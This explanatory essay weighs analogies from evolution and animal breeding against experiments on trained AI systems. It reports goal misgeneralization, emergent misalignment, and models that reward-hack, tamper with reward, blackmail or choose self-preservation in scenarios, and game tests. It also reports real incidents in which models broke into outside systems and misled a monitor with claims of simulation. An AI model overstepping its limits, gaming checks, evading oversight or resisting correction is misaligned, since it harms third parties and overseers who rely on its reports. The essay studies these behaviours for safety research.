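The pessimism comes mostly from the last two. Gillen says that most of MacAskill's list is about the whole process of building an AI, in which people inspect the results and make changes, while evolution is analogous to a single training run in which nobody intervenes. Tests and corrections therefore affect whether developers can find and fix complications, not whether complications arise. He thinks the oddities of existing language models show that current methods aren't good enough at finding or fixing complications, and that MacAskill passed over the ones that appear late.

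Other readers thought Gillen was too generous. One replied that the book never carefully distinguishes a single training run from the whole of AI development. If its argument concerned only a single run, this reader said, the book needed to explain what happens when developers look at the results and adjust. Gillen agreed that it doesn't discuss this, but he thought the omission mattered little in a book for general readers.

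His version is easier to defend than the one MacAskill attacked, and it relies much less on human history. Nobody was there to examine the first humans and notice that they liked sweetness for its own sake, so later human behaviour isn't evidence of how often a developer who was looking would miss such a thing. Human history does provide an example of a complication that appeared late, since most of the substitutes didn't exist until modern chemistry and medicine. But a defender of the book needs evidence about AI to support the claim that such problems are nearly impossible to find or fix.

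Barnett and colleagues think the evidence about technology points the other way. Cars and planes became safer because people built them, watched them fail and improved them, and they say language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares usually answer that this works only while people can survive the failures, and that alignment then has to succeed the first time. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line between survivable and fatal failures. They argue that nobody could easily switch off Microsoft, but that it could not take over the world either. They expect AI systems to pass through many intermediate stages like this, in which people can still correct mistakes.

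### Breeding for friendliness

If AI developers differ from natural selection mainly because they choose what to select for, then they are more like animal breeders. A breeder decides which animals reproduce, in what surroundings and for which qualities. Christiano thinks breeding is the better comparison and that it suggests a different and much more tentative conclusion. If people bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he thinks those humans would quite likely be friendly and correctable across the whole present range of human ability. If the friendliest and smartest of each generation carefully ran the programme, he thinks it might break down only far beyond that range.

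Dogs are the most familiar evidence. They descend from wolves, and after thousands of years among people they have smaller adrenal glands, less stress hormone and a hormonal response to human faces like the one between parents and babies. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and many of the exceptions come from lines that people bred to fight or guard. But nobody recorded how the first dogs came about, and early breeders had many aims besides friendliness.

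An experiment in Siberia comes much closer to a controlled test. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to breed silver foxes only for tameness. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter tested each pup every month, from the age of one month to six or seven months, by offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The staff did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any change in behaviour would come from the genes. Belyaev bred from only the tamest foxes, usually no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females.

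By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs, so the researchers added a new top class to their scale, the "domesticated elite". Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment after Belyaev's death, reported in 1999 that 18% of pups belonged to this class by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. After 30 to 35 generations and some 45,000 foxes, the share was 70% to 80%.

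These foxes sought people out rather than just tolerating a hand in the cage, which is closer to what a developer would want from a friendly AI than mere obedience during a test. One weakness of the experiment is that Belyaev didn't start with wild animals. Fur farmers in Canada had been breeding the foxes' ancestors since the late nineteenth century, so the foxes were already partly domesticated when he began.

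Belyaev had to wait for useful variation to appear among the pups, whereas gradient descent computes an improvement for every parameter. Language models now speak perfect English, and Simplicia doubts that anyone could breed an animal to do the same. If selective breeding can make foxes affectionate in a few decades, we might expect a more precise method to do at least as well.

### Traits that nobody was watching

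Selective breeding has also produced traits that breeders didn't want. Doomimir mentions an experiment in which researchers selected insects for small populations. The insects began eating one another's larvae, rather than having fewer young as the researchers might have expected. In another case, breeders picked the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop and got aggressive hens that reduced their neighbours' laying. Simplicia accepts both cases but blames the breeders for not thinking hard enough about what they were rewarding. The hen case supports her. Because dead hens and missing eggs are easy to see, the geneticist William Muir was later able to select birds by the output of their whole cage and get hens that were both more peaceful and more productive.

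A member of MIRI's staff raised the harder case, in which nobody is looking at the trait that changes. Tigers are bright orange because the deer they hunt can't easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see, but it didn't constrain how they look to animals with better colour vision. If developers have similar blind spots, training could produce an AI that looks right in every way they check but is very different from what they intended in some way they don't. Pugs are a related example. Their breeders started with an ordinary dog and knew what they wanted it to look like, but along with the flat faces they wanted, they got breathing trouble.

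Belyaev's foxes changed in unplanned ways too. He selected only for behaviour, but after eight to ten generations some had floppy ears, curled tails and patches of white fur. These changes were harmless, but the MIRI staff member expects worse surprises from AI, because a dog or a fox remains a mammal with familiar needs however people breed it, while a neural network has no such shared ancestry to limit what it can become.

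Critics of the tiger argument replied that it assumes all minds that could pass a set of tests are equally likely, when training favors simpler ones. This bias does reduce the number of hidden oddities we should expect. The staff member agreed that it exists and gives some reason for hope, but did not think it was strong enough to remove the problem. Blind spots in the training data also remain, because the simplest mind that fits flawed data will reproduce the flaws.

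### A test that nobody can run

The other reply to the breeding comparison is that an assistant's options grow with its power. An assistant that answers questions has few ways to get what it wants except by being helpful. If it could overpower everyone, it would have many more, and some would no doubt satisfy its desires better than helping people does. Modern technology also gave humans more ways to get what they want, but gradually, and without putting any one person in charge of the world.

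Developers can't test in advance how an AI will behave once it is able to take over. They might increase its power step by step, but one opponent of the breeding comparison likens this to testing a rebellious general's loyalty by giving him one battalion at a time. The general will wait until he has enough battalions to rebel. Developers might instead trick the AI into believing it could take over, but a clever AI would not believe it.

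The comparison with the general assumes that the AI already has a plan worth hiding. An AI whose goals were only slightly off would have less reason to behave perfectly while it gained power, so its developers could learn a good deal from the intermediate stages that Barnett and colleagues describe. Those stages would help much less with an AI that was patient and understood its situation. The fox and hen experiments can't show how likely selection for good behaviour is to produce such an AI, because no fox understood that the hand in its cage was a test.

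Even sincere affection might not be safe in a mind that surpasses ours. Simplicia imagines breeding dogs for intelligence as well as loyalty, and expects that as they surpassed us they would stay friendly and give us a share in their "hyperdog star empire". But superintelligent dogs might love having an owner more than they love any particular human. They could then design owners who never tire of throwing sticks and never leave for work, and fill the world with them instead of us. The dogs would still have the drive that people bred into them, but breeders could not have discovered the problem while the dogs had no way of making a better owner.

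## What trained AI systems show directly

Researchers can train a neural network, change its surroundings and count how often it still does what they wanted. Nobody could run that kind of test on early humans, for example by giving them access to sperm banks. Researchers started with small agents in video games and now test large language models too. Some of the failures were almost complete and others slight, and the experiments give some idea of why they varied.

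### A coin in a new place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward, to train an agent on a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it randomly instead, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

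The reward was correct, but in every training level an agent whose goal was to get the coin would have earned the same points as one whose goal was to go right, so the reward did not distinguish between them. Langosco and colleagues, who also draw the comparison with human evolution, expect an agent to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or yields reward more often.

How badly the agent failed depends on how we measure failure, just as it does for humans. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, but a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got the coin in 55.5%, because the coin was often in its path. In one level the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind the agent. The agent kept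 more than half of its objective if we count coins, as Cannell counts genes, but almost none of it if we ask what the agent was trying to do, as Soares does.

Langosco and colleagues also examined how the agent valued its surroundings. Their training method uses an "actor", which chooses moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimate rose near the end of a level, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on it. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through all 114 times it got there. So the actor and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin.

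Moving the coin in just 2% of training levels, so that going right no longer always meant getting the coin, greatly reduced the failure. If an agent that only runs right missed a moved coin 41% of the time, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did, it would lose its reward in 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of all training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result. When coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level during training, the agent learned to find them wherever they were.

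These results support Christiano's idea of training on cases where different goals would lead to different actions. But the researchers knew which two goals to separate, because they had designed the original training so that both goals led to the same actions.

More variety in training doesn't always work so quickly. In a maze game, an agent learned to go to the top right corner, where the cheese had always been during training. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese scattered over a region around that corner. Heading for the corner no longer worked every time, yet agents still relied on it until the region was quite large. Yudkowsky's explanation covers wrong goals that agree with the training objective in every case the agent has met, but these agents kept using a proxy that sometimes conflicted with the objective.

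Sometimes the training data fits more than one goal. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Either colour or shape would have identified the target during training, so the result depended on which of them this kind of network learns more readily.

The experiment most like the human case involved keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. It still opened chests, much as people still have children, but it put a lot of effort into collecting every key, which had been worthwhile only while keys were scarce.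 People do something similar when they go on accumulating money long after they could afford a large family.

Armstrong and colleagues promote a proprietary method for avoiding such failures. It compares the training levels with 50 new ones, for which it has no reward information, and produces two candidate goals. A person then looks at an example of each and picks the right one. After some practice with the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that pursued both candidates without human help got it in 65.4%. Both results are better than 59.1%, but even the first agent missed more than a quarter of the coins, and there were only two goals to choose between, while a language model's training data may fit thousands.

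### Bad lessons that spread

Developers turn a text-predicting language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

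In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that training on other kinds of bad answers had the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Models trained on correct advice didn't give such answers. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

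This differs from the CoinRun failure because the researchers rewarded bad answers on purpose. It is still useful evidence about how far learned behaviour can spread beyond the training setting, and how much of a model's earlier good behaviour remains.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three emergently misaligned models, fine-tuned on data about medicine, finance and sports respectively. Each answered 168 prompts from outside its field eight times, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers were misaligned. The underlying change was wider than these rates suggest. The researchers also measured how fine-tuning had changed the relative probability of the aligned and misaligned answers in ten prewritten pairs. All three models had shifted towards the misaligned answer in nine of the ten pairs. Fine-tuning may thus make a model a little worse almost everywhere,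 but make its answers visibly bad only where it was already close to giving bad ones.

Consistent with this, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven, and reports that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterward.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-4o's internal activity and found a pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", that was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced the misalignment. Some models that reason in writing before they answer described themselves as playing a "bad boy". Fine-tuning on bad advice apparently makes a model more likely to adopt a malicious persona it had already learned.

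The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training on 200 good examples removed it completely from a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code. Human drives, such as parental love, are much harder to change. Models are therefore easier to repair than people, provided that somebody notices the problem, but a small amount of bad data can also do harm that would take years of upbringing to produce in a human.

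Most of these experiments used data that a language model had written to be wrong. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on data that people had produced naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

### Learning to cheat

Developers rarely train a model on bad advice deliberately, but they often reward cheating by accident. For example, a model that has to write a program may find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. It begins as reward misspecification, but the habit may then spread to other situations.

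Evidence is mixed on how far learning to cheat spreads to other misaligned behavior. Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real coding tasks and saw more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose clearly when models began to cheat, but not in training runs where they never learned to cheat.

The experiments in *Shallow Beliefs* also suggest that the effect of cheating on a model's alignment depends on what the cheating means. Some models were trained with prompts that presented cheating as acceptable. They cheated too, but ended up about as well aligned as models that had never cheated. Similarly, a boxer who hits people in the ring, where everyone has agreed to it, need not conclude that he is a violent person. The researchers then tried to teach a model the same attitude in advance by training it on made-up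 documents. The model asserted that cheating was compatible with good behaviour, even under hostile questioning and in debate, but it still became misaligned.

In a much larger experiment at Anthropic, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of the company's Claude Opus on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked other organizations' systems to steal an answer key, which the same model never did before this training. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring, and its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to score well. But it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or collect reward beyond the task at hand.

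Real incidents have followed a similar pattern. Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but the evaluation partner's environments were misconfigured and gave them access. Anthropic blames recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task, and biased reasoning, in which the models tended to explain away signs that their targets were real. The models never tried to do anything except the exercise, and they did not hide what they did. In a simulated repeat of the worst incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

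In these cases the models kept the goal of completing the task but gave up the restraint that should have gone with it. The failure is partial, as when a career keeps someone from having the children they also want, but it can be dangerous.

### Examples and reasons

If a few thousand bad examples can worsen a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, good examples might improve it just as widely. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI can achieve its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before any extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

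They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced very similar temptations and resisted them. This helped surprisingly little, but transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values helped much more. In a third set of examples, a human user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

| Added training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
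| None | – | 22% |
| AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists and explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice set worked as well as the best of the other training sets with one twenty-eighth as much text, even though it looked much less like the test. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on cases similar to the test had improved the test score, where lower is better, but had not improved the audit results as much.

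Before training on the advice examples, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, a document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, only slightly lower than with no extra training.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When the model had to act by itself with access to a company's email, they think it fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

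Medieval merchants who charged interest under other names knew the rule against it but didn't accept the reason for the rule. A merchant who believed that such loans ruined the poor would have been less likely to look for a loophole. Results from Claude suggest that something similar may be true of language models, though the researchers say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from its fine-tuning examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about the values they were meant to have, then fine-tuned them on the same examples. The models generalized to different values, depending on the documents. The examples fitted more than one set of values, just as the CoinRun levels fitted more than one goal, but here the researchers could influence which values a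 model learned.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar attempt that mostly failed. Training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it worse on closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. On more realistic tests of chat and independent work, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. Anthropic's improvements, by contrast, lasted through later reinforcement learning. Both results may be right, since the two companies used different models, documents and tests, but then nobody yet knows which of those differences matter.

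Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Alien drives or human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the behaviour of existing models already supports their case. The supplement to their book lists six examples that they say fit a theory of "alien drives", which only mostly coincide with helpfulness:

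- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a fictional scenario.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

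Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human behaviours. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a real person, so they think the list fits a theory of "human drives" better. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use these systems every day, in situations that were not in the training data, and have not caught them plotting to kill everyone. They argue that it would be absurd to think, without specific evidence, that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everybody.

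An online commenter under the name S.K. answered their essay line by line. S.K. argues that a human drive can't easily explain why GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it. Grok adopted a MechaHitler persona after its developers told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and S.K. argues that hardly anyone would respond to that instruction in the same way. S.K. adds that if the drives are human, aligning an AI may be no easier than stopping the Germans from embracing Nazism would have been.

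Research on where the bad behaviour comes from mostly supports Barnett and colleagues. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with public parameters. They found internal features that could raise an aligned model's rate of misalignment to as much as 62%, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Claude's worse behaviour under other names also looks more like the influence of fiction than an alien desire.

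But motives that come from human writing are not necessarily safe. People write about villains who want to dominate the world, and an AI with that motive is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Models also acquire these motives in a way that people don't. Models trained to give bad advice about car maintenance have gone on to recommend bank robbery, which we would not expect from an apprentice who had learned to service cars badly.

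The behaviour is rare in ordinary conversation, but it was not rare in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coding or in ChatGPT after the update. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud when they worked as independent agents. The rates of 22% and 80% in other studies come from situations that researchers designed to elicit misbehaviour, so they don't measure how often a model would misbehave in normal use.

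The comparison with the colleague is also weaker than it looks. We trust her cookies partly because we know a lot about what people want, but what AI systems want is the question in dispute. Still, Barnett and colleagues are right that a theory of hidden motives needs evidence beyond the fact that friendly behaviour has many possible explanations.

Some of researchers' optimism comes from the same observation about human text. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that models inherit many humanlike motivations from their first stage of training. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, says that models now understand human values "fairly innately". The experiment with the made-up documents suggests that such understanding may not be enough.

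### Tests that a model can recognize

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. It had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers partly suppressed its internal representation of being tested, its misalignment rate rose to about 8%. Anthropic had also trained the model on dilemmas resembling those in the tests. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaves in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 does.

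Believing that nothing is real can also make a model behave worse. During the worst of the security incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its statements about a simulation may have been more an excuse than a belief. They also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which accepted the model's reasoning and would have missed the attack.

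Anthropic's ordinary checks before release had not revealed misalignment this serious. Qi and colleagues likewise found it very hard to tell from normal alignment tests that anything was wrong with the model they had deliberately trained to cheat. Researchers can sometimes catch a problem by reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

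No experiment so far has given a model the freedom the argument from evolution is about. S.K. points out that no known model could survive without people or take over from them, so even a model with that goal would gain nothing by trying. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to training a network to recognize forks. Most tests of language models are like showing the network a new fork of a familiar design. Going from a helpful chatbot to a system that runs the world is more like showing it a wooden fork with two tines, from below, through a glass table.

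Some safety researchers, like Barnett and colleagues, expect to cover that distance in small steps. Transformer names Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Garriga-Alonso, who thinks no new model will be far enough ahead of the others to take over. The security incidents partly support the hope of learning from failures, because people found them and newer models did less harm in the simulated repeat. They also show that a step can be larger than it looks, because Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted limits.
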